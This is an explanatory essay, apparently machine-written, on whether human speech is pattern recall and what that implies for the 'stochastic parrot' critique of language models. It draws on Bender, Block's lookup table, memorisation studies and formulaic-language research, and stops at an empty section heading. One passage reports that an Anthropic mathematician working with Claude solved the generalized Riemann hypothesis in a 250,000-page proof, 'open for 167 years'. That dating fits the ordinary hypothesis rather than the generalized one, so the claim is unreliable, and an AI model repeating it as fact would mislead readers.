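# Whether human speech is also pattern recall, and what the comparison shows about machine understanding

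## The parrot comparison and its history

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write fluent prose, but critics have long argued that they do this by recombining patterns from their training text, without understanding what the words are about. The best-known name for such a system is "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance). A common reply is that people also talk largely in phrases picked up from others, so if recombining patterns rules out understanding in a machine, it should rule it out in people too. How good that reply is depends partly on how people produce speech, which linguists and psychologists have studied for decades, and partly on what we mean by understanding.

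Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the most famous version of this reply. On 4 December 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Emily Bender, the University of Washington computational linguist who coined the phrase, responded in *You Are Not a Parrot* (2023), a New York Magazine profile by Elizabeth Weil. She said that this move comes up "ridiculously frequently", and that people want so much to believe in intelligent machines that they will devalue themselves to match what a model can do. Neither of them offered evidence about how people talk. Altman was probably half joking, and Bender addressed why someone would want to make the claim, not whether it is true.

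### The 2021 definition

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. The paper is mainly about the cost of ever larger models and the biases in text scraped from the web. It was notorious before it came out. Two of its authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's Ethical AI team, and Weil reports that Google first approved the paper and then told its employees to take their names off it. Gebru refused, and lost her job in December 2020. Mitchell lost hers in February 2021, a month before publication, and appears on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Both believe Google was retaliating.

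The definition comes at the end of a passage about how readers interpret text. Bender and colleagues argue that people in conversation each have something to get across (a communicative intent) and keep a rough picture of what the other knows and believes. Readers likewise build a partial model of a writer they have never met, and the habit is so strong that they find coherence even in text that no person wrote. Bender and colleagues then assert that text from a language model rests on no communicative intent, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data "never included sharing thoughts ..." and the machine cannot do so. They therefore define a language model as a system "for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by statistics on which forms tend to go together and "without any reference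 to meaning".

That sentence makes one claim about mechanism, that observed sequences are stitched together by probability, and another about meaning, that this happens without reference to meaning. Either claim can be true without the other. A neighbour who says "I'm sorry for your loss" is using a string that millions of people have used, and means it. A machine might compute something far more elaborate than stitching and still not be trying to tell anybody anything. Altman's tweet is much easier to defend if he was conceding only the claim about mechanism.

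In a footnote, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" considers larger systems that steer a model's output towards a chosen style or topic, and denies that steering amounts to communicative intent. It suggests that one way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of its output. This test is as much social as psychological, and no discovery about a network's inner workings would be enough to settle whether a system passes it.

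The claim about meaning divided specialists early on. Bender holds that meaning needs referents, the things and ideas in the world that words pick out. In 2020 she used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that a learner exposed only to text would lack them. Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, told Weil that this position is narrow. He favours the view that describing the contexts where a word appears is describing its meaning. If he is right, a system that has learned those contexts has at least some of the meaning, and the last clause of the definition is false.

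### How a language model works

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and largest stage of training, next-token prediction, developers feed an enormous body of text to a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At every point in the text the network computes a probability for each token that might come next. Suppose the text so far is "She put milk and sugar in her". A half-trained model might give these values, with the remaining tenth or so spread over thousands of other tokens:

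| Candidate | Probability | Penalty if it is the actual next word |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| coffee | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| pocket | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a confident wrong guess gets a large penalty. If the sentence continues with "coffee", the penalty is 1.20, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make it slightly smaller. To make its predictions, the network computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. The procedure raises the score of "coffee" in proportion to 0.70, the difference between its probability and 1, and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability, which is 0.60 for "tea" and close to zero for "pocket". It then moves on to the next token, repeating this process trillions of times. The network uses the same parameters for every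 sentence, so an adjustment for this one also changes its predictions for others, including sentences that appear nowhere in the training text.

To write, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities ("tea" six times in ten), which is the stochastic step, then adds it to the text and computes again.

Bender and colleagues trace the idea of a language model to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in 1949. For decades the usual version was the n-gram model, which counted how often a word followed the few words before it, usually five or fewer. One such model for English held 1.8 trillion sequences. "Parrot" describes an n-gram model quite literally, since the model consists of observed sequences and their counts. GPT-3, a leading model when Bender and colleagues wrote, had 175 billion parameters fitted to 570 gigabytes of text. It contained no list of sequences,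 though people can get models of this kind to reproduce some of their training text. Bender and colleagues count both as language models because they define the term as any system trained to predict strings, whatever goes on inside it.

A model fresh from this first stage, a base model, continues text and does little else. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave some examples in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a column from 2026. She typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early and small model, and it ran on as if in mid-sentence, about a president who resigned under fire and entered Congress in 1887. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it produced a muddled story about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor. (GPT-2 is also just weak, as Piper admits, so not all of the muddle comes from the missing later training.)

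Two further kinds of training turn a base model into a chatbot. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now use reinforcement learning extensively on problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming.

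Piper concludes that the parrot label fits only the base model. A reader replied under the column that every language model at every stage is a next-token predictor, and that later training merely shifts the probabilities. The reader is right about the output, since a finished chatbot still emits one token at a time from a list of probabilities. But training changes what those probabilities mean. In a base model, a probability of 0.30 for "coffee" estimates how likely human text is to continue with that word. After reinforcement learning, a high probability partly reflects that similar choices led to answers that scored well, whether or not anybody wrote that way. "It predicts the next word" is therefore a poor description of the training. Piper's examples neither support nor refute the reader's other claim, that almost all the information in a chatbot comes from the base model.

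### Parrots before computers

People have used parrots to distinguish speech from thought for nearly four centuries. In part five of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes remarked that magpies and parrots can utter words as people do but cannot show that they think what they say. He also imagined a machine that would ask what you want when touched in one place and cry out that you are hurting it when touched in another. But he thought no machine could arrange its words in varied ways to answer the sense of everything said in its presence, as even the dullest people can.

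Descartes treated flexible, fitting replies as evidence of thought, and parrots' inability to give them as evidence that parrots don't think. Present chatbots reply fittingly on nearly any subject, so anyone who still calls them parrots needs a reason other than Descartes' test. Bender and her co-authors appeal instead to the chatbots' lack of intent and reference.

John Locke applied the comparison to people. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), book III, chapter ii, section 7, he observed that children learn many words before they have the ideas the words stand for. Some people, "not only children but men", therefore speak several words just as parrots do, because they have learned the sounds and grown used to them. Words used this way, he added, are only noise. Locke's criticism applies to individual words, so the same person can parrot one word and understand the next.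 A speaker parrots a word when they don't connect it to an idea, even if the sentence containing it is original.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz coined the word "psittacism", from the Latin for parrot, for reasoning in words without attending to what they mean. It appears in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a point-by-point reply to Locke written around 1704 but published only in 1765. Leibniz uses the idea to explain why people tell themselves that virtue is better and then act otherwise. He says they often reason in words with the object itself almost absent from their minds, and such thoughts don't move them to act. He compares this to an algebraist calculating without looking at the geometrical figure. The algebraist still gets the right answer, so on Leibniz's account, handling symbols without attending to their meaning can be perfectly good reasoning, but it doesn't influence feeling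 and action.

In "Politics and the English Language" (1946), George Orwell complained that bad political writers string together ready-made phrases, and that this partly replaces their own thinking. He described modern writing at its worst as gumming together long strips of words that someone else has already put in order. That is very close to the wording of the 2021 definition, but Orwell was describing people. He added that a speaker who reels off such phrases has gone some way towards turning himself into a machine, because the noises come out of his larynx but his brain is not involved as it would be if he were choosing his words.

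Locke, Leibniz and Orwell are good witnesses that people sometimes talk like parrots, but they don't support the stronger claim in "so r u" that people never do anything else. Locke wrote of some people and several words, Leibniz said "often", and Orwell thought that a writer who took trouble could break the habit. Each of them contrasted parroted speech with speech whose author attends to the meaning, and their reproach makes no sense without that contrast. They were also reporting what they noticed, without counts or experiments.

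People have also used the charge of mere imitation to belittle others who understood what they were saying. Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* begins with Thomas Jefferson's dismissal of the poems of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman, and argues that critics of language models are dismissing the models in the same way. Wheatley's case is a good reason to distrust the charge when someone makes it without evidence. But it doesn't show that the charge is false of a particular machine, because nobody doubts on reflection that Wheatley understood her own poems, whereas it is still in dispute whether a model understands its output.

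### The dispute in 2026

Bender has not changed her position. In February 2026 she told El País, in *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), that a language pairs form with meaning and that the models manipulate only the form, imitating how people use language in many contexts. In November she told El Español, in *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), that readers imagine a mind behind the text because human writers draw on context and knowledge, but that there is no such mind behind a model's text. She explained in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that the parrot phrase is a way to "make vivid" that these systems do not understand. On that explanation, her argument depends on the claim about meaning, and the stitching is more of an illustration.

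Her co-author Margaret Mitchell makes a more modest point than Bender. In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell (2026) writes that the framing was designed to name an error in logic, which is to conclude that models are intelligent because they produce fluent language and people associate fluent language with intelligence. A bad inference can still have a true conclusion, so one could accept Mitchell's version and still think, on other grounds, that some models understand some things.

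Sympathetic readers have trouble with the wording too. The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, went through the 2021 passage sentence by sentence. He notes that the line about training data is easy to rebut, since much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with someone, but he answers that the data capture the surface of that sharing without the intent. He finds it hardest to accept the claim that the text does not rest on any model of the reader's mind, because companies now use human ratings to tune their models towards an imagined reader. He keeps a narrower reading, in which a stochastic parrot is a system that produces fluent text with no informed intention and no accountability.

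On the other side, the blogger Scott Alexander makes a fuller argument for the view in Altman's one-liner in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He starts from predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself. He argues that at the level where a model is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor too, and that at the levels where a person is something more, so is the model. Locke and Orwell were writing about the stock phrases people repeat, while Alexander is writing about how the brain gets organised in the first place, so evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

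A comment in *Nature* in February 2026 brought the dispute to a wider public. In it, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current models already have general intelligence by the standards people apply to one another. Erika Johnson, in an account for their university, UC San Diego, describes the parrot objection they were answering, that models merely recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that good output proves little by itself. He argued that a big enough lookup table, which pairs every possible input with a ready-made answer, would produce the same output with no intelligence, so it matters how the answers are produced. Eight days after the comment appeared, Bender gave a lecture, *Resisting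 Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), in which she showed a slide reading "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" and went straight on to definitions of dehumanisation.

The prediction about new problems has fared badly. AI can now do many of the problems that professors would once have given doctoral students for their dissertations, according to Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"*. These problems have no published answers, so the training data contains no solutions to copy. Even if solving them involves recombination, "haphazardly stitching together" is not a serious description of the process. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a solution to a far harder problem, the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. The solution runs to about 250,000 pages, and human mathematicians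 will need time to check it. Other parts of the criticism still stand, because results like these don't show that a model was trying to tell anyone anything, or that its words connect with the world in whatever way Bender thinks meaning requires. In the *Nautilus* article, a mathematician of 45 years' standing distinguishes having a proof from understanding why it works, and worries that the understanding could now disappear.

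The forum essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* seems about right in concluding that the parrot criticism is refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others, and that the confusion persists because nobody defined it clearly. The reply that people are parrots too is also unclear. It could mean that people reuse whole phrases, that they often don't attend to what they are saying, or that their brains learn by prediction, and any of these claims could be true without the others. The question of how far human speech is pattern recall, in any of these senses, has to be kept separate from the question of what such recall would show about whether machines understand.

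## What "pattern recall" can mean

People use "pattern recall" to mean at least five processes. They differ in what a speaker keeps in memory, what the speaker has to work out while speaking, and which new situations the speaker can handle.

| Process | Kept in memory | Worked out when speaking | New situations covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim retrieval | Whole strings, each tied to a cue | Which string goes with the cue | None |
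| Slot-filling | Frames with gaps, and words that fit each gap | Which frame and which words to use | New combinations of frame and words |
| Analogy | Individual past examples and their circumstances | Which example is most similar, and how to adapt it | Situations close to a remembered one |
| Statistical generalisation | Tendencies drawn from many examples, most of them forgotten | How probable the tendencies make each thing one might say | Any situation, though less reliably the further it is from past examples |
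| Abstract rule | A rule about categories such as "subject", and the words in each category | Which category each part belongs to, and what the rule then gives | Anything that fits the categories, however strange |

The boundaries between these categories are rough, because a frame with enough gaps starts to look like a rule, and an analogy that draws on thousands of examples at once is hard to tell from statistical generalisation.

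Suppose a diner says, "Could you pass the salt?" If she is retrieving the sentence verbatim, she learned it whole, perhaps from a phrasebook, as a way to ask for salt. She may not know which word means salt, and she can't ask for the pepper. If she is filling a slot, she knows the frame "Could you pass the ...?" and a stock of nouns, so she can also ask for the pepper or the chutney. She gets stuck when she needs to change the frame itself, for instance to ask her neighbour to slide the salt along to somebody else.

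Slot-filling can make a program look more intelligent than it is. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for key words and answered a sentence containing "father" with a stock reply about fathers. When someone typed "You don't agree with me", it swapped the pronouns, put the result into a frame and answered, "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, but ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to test it.

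A diner who works by analogy adapts a sentence she remembers rather than using a frame. She recalls her aunt asking "Could you pass the bread?", notices that wanting salt is much the same, and changes the noun. What she says depends on which request she recalls. If she remembers her brother saying "Chuck us the bread", she will say "Chuck us the salt". *Case-based medical informatics*, a paper on reasoning from past cases in medicine, notes that researchers have built both language software and models of human language processing around stored examples of this sort.

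In statistical generalisation, the diner has heard thousands of requests and forgotten nearly all of them, but she retains tendencies from them. For example, "could you" goes with small favours and people one doesn't know well, and "pass" goes with things on tables. Together, these tendencies make "Could you pass the salt?" very probable here. They would also give her something suitable to say if she had to ask a judge for a stapler, even though she has never made or heard such a request.

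Finally, she may be applying a rule. English forms a yes-or-no question by moving the auxiliary verb of the main clause in front of its subject, so "you could pass the salt" becomes "could you pass the salt". The rule works with nouns she has never heard and with unfamiliar sentence structures. "The man who is sitting by the window could pass the salt" becomes "Could the man who is sitting by the window pass the salt?" Someone who had instead learned to move whichever auxiliary comes first would begin, "Is the man who sitting by the window ..."

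The rule alone produces only a question about the neighbour's abilities. She must have learned from examples that English speakers use this question as a request, and that "Are you able to pass the salt?" would sound odd, so even this short sentence probably draws on more than one process.

All five diners would get the salt, and a neighbour who heard only that sentence couldn't tell them apart. He would have to change the situation and see who got stuck, or find out what was going on in their heads.

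### Block's lookup machine

The lookup table that Tim Maudlin raised against the *Nature* comment is the extreme case of verbatim retrieval. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), Drew McDermott traces the idea to a passing remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1956 and credits the philosopher Block with the first thorough analysis.

Block was attacking the view that intelligence is simply a matter of behaviour. The best-known version of that view relies on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because judges can be gullible or biased against machines, Block first strengthened the view by removing the judge and treating intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone might say. He then described a machine that would have this capacity.

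There are only so many words, and a person can type only so many of them in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list all the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write them as Block's Aunt Bertha would. They store the list on tape in a machine. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one of those and types its fourth sentence. It can continue this way for the full hour.

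Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the tape. He compares the machine to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. The man is copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the grandmasters are playing each other, and we can't judge his skill from the moves. Block concludes that two systems could give the same replies in every possible conversation while only one was intelligent. He uses the name psychologism for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

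Block rules out only one kind of processing, and he admits that he can't say exactly what "richness" the machine lacks. He thinks that Martians who talked and acted like us would be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently, so showing that a language model differs from a brain isn't enough to apply his argument to it. Anyone who uses the argument that way has to show that the model works like Block's machine or has some other disqualifying process.

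He also considered whether people are lookup machines, and found the idea hard to take seriously. It would mean that somebody had long ago recorded the remark you just heard, together with your answer, and put both into your brain. He wrote that people are no doubt more mechanical than some of them like to think, but that there is "a vast gap" between that and being a machine of this sort.

Not everybody accepts that the table is no more intelligent than a toaster. McDermott points out that the table need not come from a team of people inventing replies. If someone wrote a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table of its responses to every possible input. Anyone who credited the original program with thoughts should then credit the table with them too. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour,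 not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if McDermott is right, nobody could tell from the conversation alone whether the table has thoughts, because that depends on where its entries came from.

### How big the table would have to be

Block needed his machine only to be logically possible, so it didn't matter to him whether anyone could build one. But the size of the table matters if we want to know how people and language models actually talk, because neither could store a table that large.

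A modest vocabulary of 10,000 words allows (10⁴)²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of 20 words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are gibberish. Block cites George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. An estimate by Claude Shannon leads to the same figure. He estimated that English carries about one bit of information per letter, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no choice. That makes about five bits per word and 100 bits for 20 words, enough to distinguish 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possibilities.

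For the brain's capacity, we can use figures from *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019), which estimates how much an English-speaking adult has learned about the language and cites older estimates of the capacity of human memory as a whole. For a model, we can use Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model from October 2026 that has 3 trillion parameters according to The Tribune's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

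| Store | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| An adult's knowledge of how English works | about 10⁷ |
| Human memory, estimated from performance on memory tasks | about 10⁹ |
| Human memory, upper bound from the number of synapses in the cortex | about 10¹³ |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 3.6 bits per parameter | about 10¹³ |
| A table with a single bit for each 20-word English sentence | about 10³⁰ |

Neither a brain nor a language model can be a pure lookup table. Even if each reply took only one bit, which is hardly enough, the largest of these memories would be too small by a factor of 10¹⁷. The figure for the model is an extrapolation, since Morris and colleagues tested models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but no plausible error would close a gap this large. Kimi also accepts inputs of up to a million tokens.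 Even with only 10,000 different tokens, the number of possible inputs of that length is a 1 followed by four million zeros.

A bigger machine wouldn't help much. Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) lets the machine use the whole universe as its tape, with a generous 10²⁰⁰ bits of storage. Because the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, the tape would be full after about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. His *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) also accounts for the speed of light. A reply stored too far away can't arrive before the test is over, which limits the useful size of the tape and cuts the longest possible conversation to about 27 seconds. For a machine a mile in radius with a more realistic storage density, he calculates less than six seconds.

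Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tape could fit inside a human head. Shieber replies that physics limits the information in any region of space, however finely matter divides. Block proposed shrinking the task by using Basic English, a simplified English of 850 words, but that still leaves about 10⁵⁸ strings of 20 words. He also proposed combining some stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. Such a machine would no longer be a pure lookup table, and Block conceded that tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

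Even if people could store the lookup table, they would have trouble using it, because they would have to match the conversation so far word for word. According to *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, people can hold only four to seven unrelated items in sequence, while speech arrives at five or six syllables a second. Listeners cope by quickly recoding what they hear into more abstract chunks, from sounds to words to the gist of the conversation.

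None of this means that people or models retrieve nothing verbatim. Morris and colleagues devised a way to measure how much a model has memorised, as opposed to what it could have worked out. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits a compression program needs to store that text with the model's help. If the model gives the text a probability p, the cost is −log₂ p bits. They compare the model with a reference model, usually a larger one with much more training text, which stands in for general knowledge of how such texts go:

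bits memorised = (cost with the reference model alone) − (cost with both models available)

Suppose the training text contained somebody's ten-digit phone number. A reference model that wasn't trained on the number needs about 33 bits to encode it. If the model under test gives the number a probability of one half, it needs only 1 bit, so it has memorised about 32 bits. The model under test may also need few bits to encode "Could you pass the salt?", but the reference model does too, so hardly any of that sentence counts as memorised. The same is true of the answer to a sum, if the reference model can do arithmetic.

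The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from training models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could only do well by memorising. They memorised more and more until they reached that limit. On real text they also memorised until they reached their limit, but as the amount of text grew further, they memorised less and generalised more. Developers normally train a model on far more text than it could hold. Morris and colleagues mention a model that takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on some 7 terabytes of text, over 200 times its size.

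Some facts have to be memorized because they can't be deduced from anything else. Li's example is the year a Chinese university's hacking contest began, 2014. Developers keep finding ways to fit the same skill into a smaller model, but Li compared 100 models from different dates and found no clear sign that newer models of a given size could recall more obscure facts. A person or a model can only produce a fact like the contest's date from memory, so recalling it is not evidence of a lack of understanding.

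The other four processes need far less storage than a lookup table. A frame with three gaps and a thousand words for each gap gives a billion sentences. Rules seem to need even less. Of the 12.5 million bits that Mollica and Piantadosi attribute to an adult speaker, about 12 million concern the meanings of words and only about 700 concern syntax. Shieber holds that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything without an exponentially large store. The arithmetic rules out the lookup table, but it doesn't prove Shieber's claim by itself, and it doesn't refute people who deny that language models understand, because they usually have statistical generalisation in mind.

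### Training goals and mechanisms

Knowing what task a model was trained on doesn't tell us how the model does it. N-gram models and GPT-3 both predict the next word, but they do it in quite different ways. Critics often argue that since training rewards predicting the next word, the model does nothing else, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the task alone. Gomes and Shyam make a similar point in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (2024), where they describe next-token prediction as a method of acquiring language that implies nothing about how a system then uses it.

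Scott Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten develops this into an argument about levels. On the outermost level, evolution shaped people for survival and reproduction, and companies shape models to suit their own ends. Evolution couldn't write the words of your native language or your mother's face into the genome, so it supplied ways of learning. Alexander considers predictive coding, or learning by prediction, the most powerful of these. Companies likewise trained their models to predict the next token instead of programming in every fact by hand. The next level down contains what that learning builds, such as a grasp of what tigers do or a method for adding numbers. The lowest level contains the physical details, which are strange in both cases. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude keeps track of its place in a line of text with helical shapes in a six-dimensional space, and neuroscientists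 have described doughnut-shaped codes in the brain cells that track location.

Alexander says that the parrot argument confuses these levels. A child may have learned to add partly because addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But when she does a sum now, she follows the steps of addition, such as carrying the one, and isn't predicting the teacher or trying to reproduce. Similarly, a model trained to predict the next token need not reach its answer by working out which word usually follows "three".

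Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use evolution for the same purpose. They write that if a language model is just a next-token predictor, then people are "just 'next-child producers'". They are mocking the assumption that a simple goal must produce a simple system, since reproduction is about as simple as a goal can be and it produced human beings.

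As Alexander admits, the comparison with evolution is slightly off, because evolution corresponds to the AI company, and next-token prediction corresponds to the brain's own learning. But hardly anyone disputes the premise of that comparison, while the one he prefers, with the brain's learning, depends on how much the brain really learns by prediction. If predictive coding turned out to be a minor part of how the brain learns, people would no longer be predictors at the same level as models, but it would still be a mistake to infer a simple mechanism from a simple goal.

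A good objection to both comparisons is that a goal can limit what a system learns even if it doesn't dictate the mechanism. Evolution left people with a craving for sugar, and it would be hard to explain that craving without mentioning survival. Next-token prediction should similarly affect what a model learns. Training never pushes a network to draw a distinction that doesn't affect what people write. If most of the pages that mention a certain myth repeat it as fact, then repeating it is the best prediction. A person who wrongly believes that the ice will hold finds out by stepping on it, whereas a model in its first stage of training is corrected by more text. Li also argues that each model has a frequency cutoff and loses facts that appear too rarely in the training text to reach it.

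Alexander accepts that some differences between people and models may be important, and attributes them to the particular prediction tasks that shaped each. He leaves the difference between tokens and sensory input for another essay. Hussain and colleagues concede that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text, and that competition for resources may have pushed evolution towards goals that favour thinking. They reply that people wrote the training text for reasons of their own, so a model that captured those reasons would predict the text better. This argument makes it plausible that training teaches more than surface patterns, but doesn't show how much more. They also cite a 2024 paper by Thomas McCoy and colleagues whose title describes language models as "shaped by the problem they are trained to solve". They take such work to qualify claims about what models can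 do, not to deny that models have any cognition.

That seems the right way to treat the objection. The training goal is a good guide to where a model's weaknesses may lie, but someone still has to test for each one. It is also a less complete guide than it used to be, because developers now also rely on reinforcement learning.

### How the ambiguity misleads

Cohn-Gordon, in *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind*, calls the parrot phrase a "deepity", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a statement that seems profound because it has two readings, one true but trivial and the other false but important if it were true. The trivial reading, according to Cohn-Gordon, is that a model produces words as a probabilistic function of earlier words and other data, which one could also say of a person. The important reading is that the model has no grasp of what anyone is trying to communicate, so it answers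 well only on questions it has encountered before. As a counterexample, Cohn-Gordon describes ChatGPT correctly translating a sentence into "the language spoken in the country of which Madrid is the capital". This is good evidence against verbatim retrieval but weaker evidence about communicative intent, which Bender treats as a separate matter.

The reply that people recall patterns too can fail because the defender and the critic mean different things by "pattern recall". Suppose a critic says that models only recall patterns, meaning that they stitch together strings from their training text. A defender answers that people also learn language by picking up statistical tendencies from what they hear. Both statements could be true, but the defender hasn't answered the critic, who was talking about verbatim retrieval. If the critic's complaint is instead that models do nothing except generalise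 statistically over text, the defender doesn't answer it by pointing out that people say "I'm sorry for your loss" in the same words as everybody else.

People sometimes retrieve a phrase whole, but that doesn't make them equivalent to a machine that only retrieves, if there is such a machine. Critics of models have to be specific too. Hussain and colleagues complain that people who dismiss models as mere memorisers often give no evidence of how much a model relies on memory, don't explain why memorising is at odds with thinking, and overlook how much people rely on memory in tasks meant to test reasoning. Philosophers call it a parity argument when someone argues that a feature can't count against machine understanding because people who understand have it too. A parity argument about pattern recall works only if people and models use the same process and people rely on it about as heavily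 as models do.

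## How much of human speech is prefabricated

People who speak in stored phrases should repeat the same strings of words, so verbatim retrieval and slot-filling are the easiest kinds of pattern recall to look for in ordinary speech. Linguists use the term "formulaic sequence" for a string that speakers store and retrieve whole, or seem to. Buerki's *Furiously fast* reports that linguists' estimates of these sequences' share of a text range from 16% to over 80%, depending on the kind of text and on what the linguists count.

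### Two puzzles about native speakers

Much of the research goes back to a 1983 paper by the linguists Andrew Pawley and Frances Syder. They noticed that knowing grammar and vocabulary doesn't explain how native speakers choose natural phrasing or how they talk fluently.

"My name is Maria" and "I have the name Maria" are both grammatical and mean the same thing, but native speakers introduce themselves with the first. Wiktorsson (2002), in *Register Differences between Prefabs in Native and EFL English*, uses this pair to explain the puzzle of why speakers choose one grammatical sentence over another. Pawley and Syder held that only a small proportion of grammatical sentences sound natural. Pawley (1985), in *On Speech Formulas and Linguistic Competence*, took a speaker's story about uncles who came to Christmas dinner in uniform and rewrote it in grammatical but unnatural English. "I had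 four uncles" became "The brothers of my parents were four", and a Christmas the speaker would always remember became "There is not a time when my remembering that Christmas will not take place." Learners of English have the same trouble with short phrases. Many write "did the mistake", as Ellis, Simpson-Vlach and Maynard (2008) point out in *Formulaic Language in Native and Second Language Speakers*, because they can know what "mistake" means without knowing which verb goes with it.

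People seem to talk faster than they can compose. Pawley reports that connected speech usually comes in bursts of about three to ten words, and that speakers tend to slow down or stop when a phrase contains more than one or two novel words. According to Conklin and Schmitt's *The Processing of Formulaic Language* (2012), Pawley and Syder put the limit for newly composed speech at a single clause of eight to ten words. Yet people can say all thirteen words of "You can lead a horse to water, but you can't make him drink" without hesitating.

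Pawley and Syder explained both puzzles by how memory works. Working memory, which holds whatever a person is dealing with at the moment, has very little room, but long-term memory has plenty, so it helps to store common phrases and even whole clauses ready for use. Pawley illustrates this with a New Zealander of about 70 describing a family party from his childhood. His Uncle Bert was "the life and soul of the party" and had a black bottle, and the more sips he took out of it, the worse his stories got. Pawley finds a formula behind nearly every clause. Some are fixed, and others are frames with gaps, like "the more ..., the worse ...". He lists more than forty formulas for the verb "think" alone, from "Think nothing of it!" to "Who do you think you are?", and estimates that English has tens of thousands of frames.

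A formula in Pawley's sense is a standard form paired with a familiar idea, so learning a formula includes learning what it is for. "Good morning" is a formula when it is a greeting, but not when it describes the weather. Many formulas also have their own grammatical rules. Changing "Who do you think you are?" to "Who do you think you will be?" turns a reproach into a real question.

John Sinclair, a linguist who compiled dictionaries from large collections of text, described two ways of producing and interpreting language. Under the open choice principle, a speaker fills each position in a sentence with any word that the grammar allows. Under the idiom principle, a speaker draws on a large number of "semi-preconstructed phrases that constitute single choices", even though a grammarian could take them apart. For example, a speaker chooses "of course" as a unit, although it is written as two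 words. According to Wray (2012), in *What Do We (Think We) Know About Formulaic Language?*, Sinclair gave the idiom principle priority, holding that people look for a meaning for the whole string first and break it down only if they have to. Someone who reads "He kicked the bucket" will probably assume that a man has died, and will return to the individual words only if the sentence continues "and soaked the carpet".

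In 2002 Alison Wray defined a formulaic sequence as a string of words, with or without gaps, that "is, or appears to be, prefabricated", meaning that the speaker retrieves it whole from memory instead of building it by grammar. Buerki (2018), in *Formulaic sequences*, explains that she included "appears to be" because retrieval happens in the speaker's head, where it is hard to detect even in an experiment, and someone working from a transcript can judge only by appearances. *Formulaic sequence (FS) cannot be an umbrella term in SLA*, a paper on second language acquisition, objects that researchers use the term both for phrases that are formulaic in a language and for phrases that a particular speaker stores whole. A phrase can be one without being the other. A plumber may have a stored sentence about her call-out charge that nobody else uses, and a teenager may never have heard "at sixes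 and sevens", though it is formulaic in English.

### Counting the formulas

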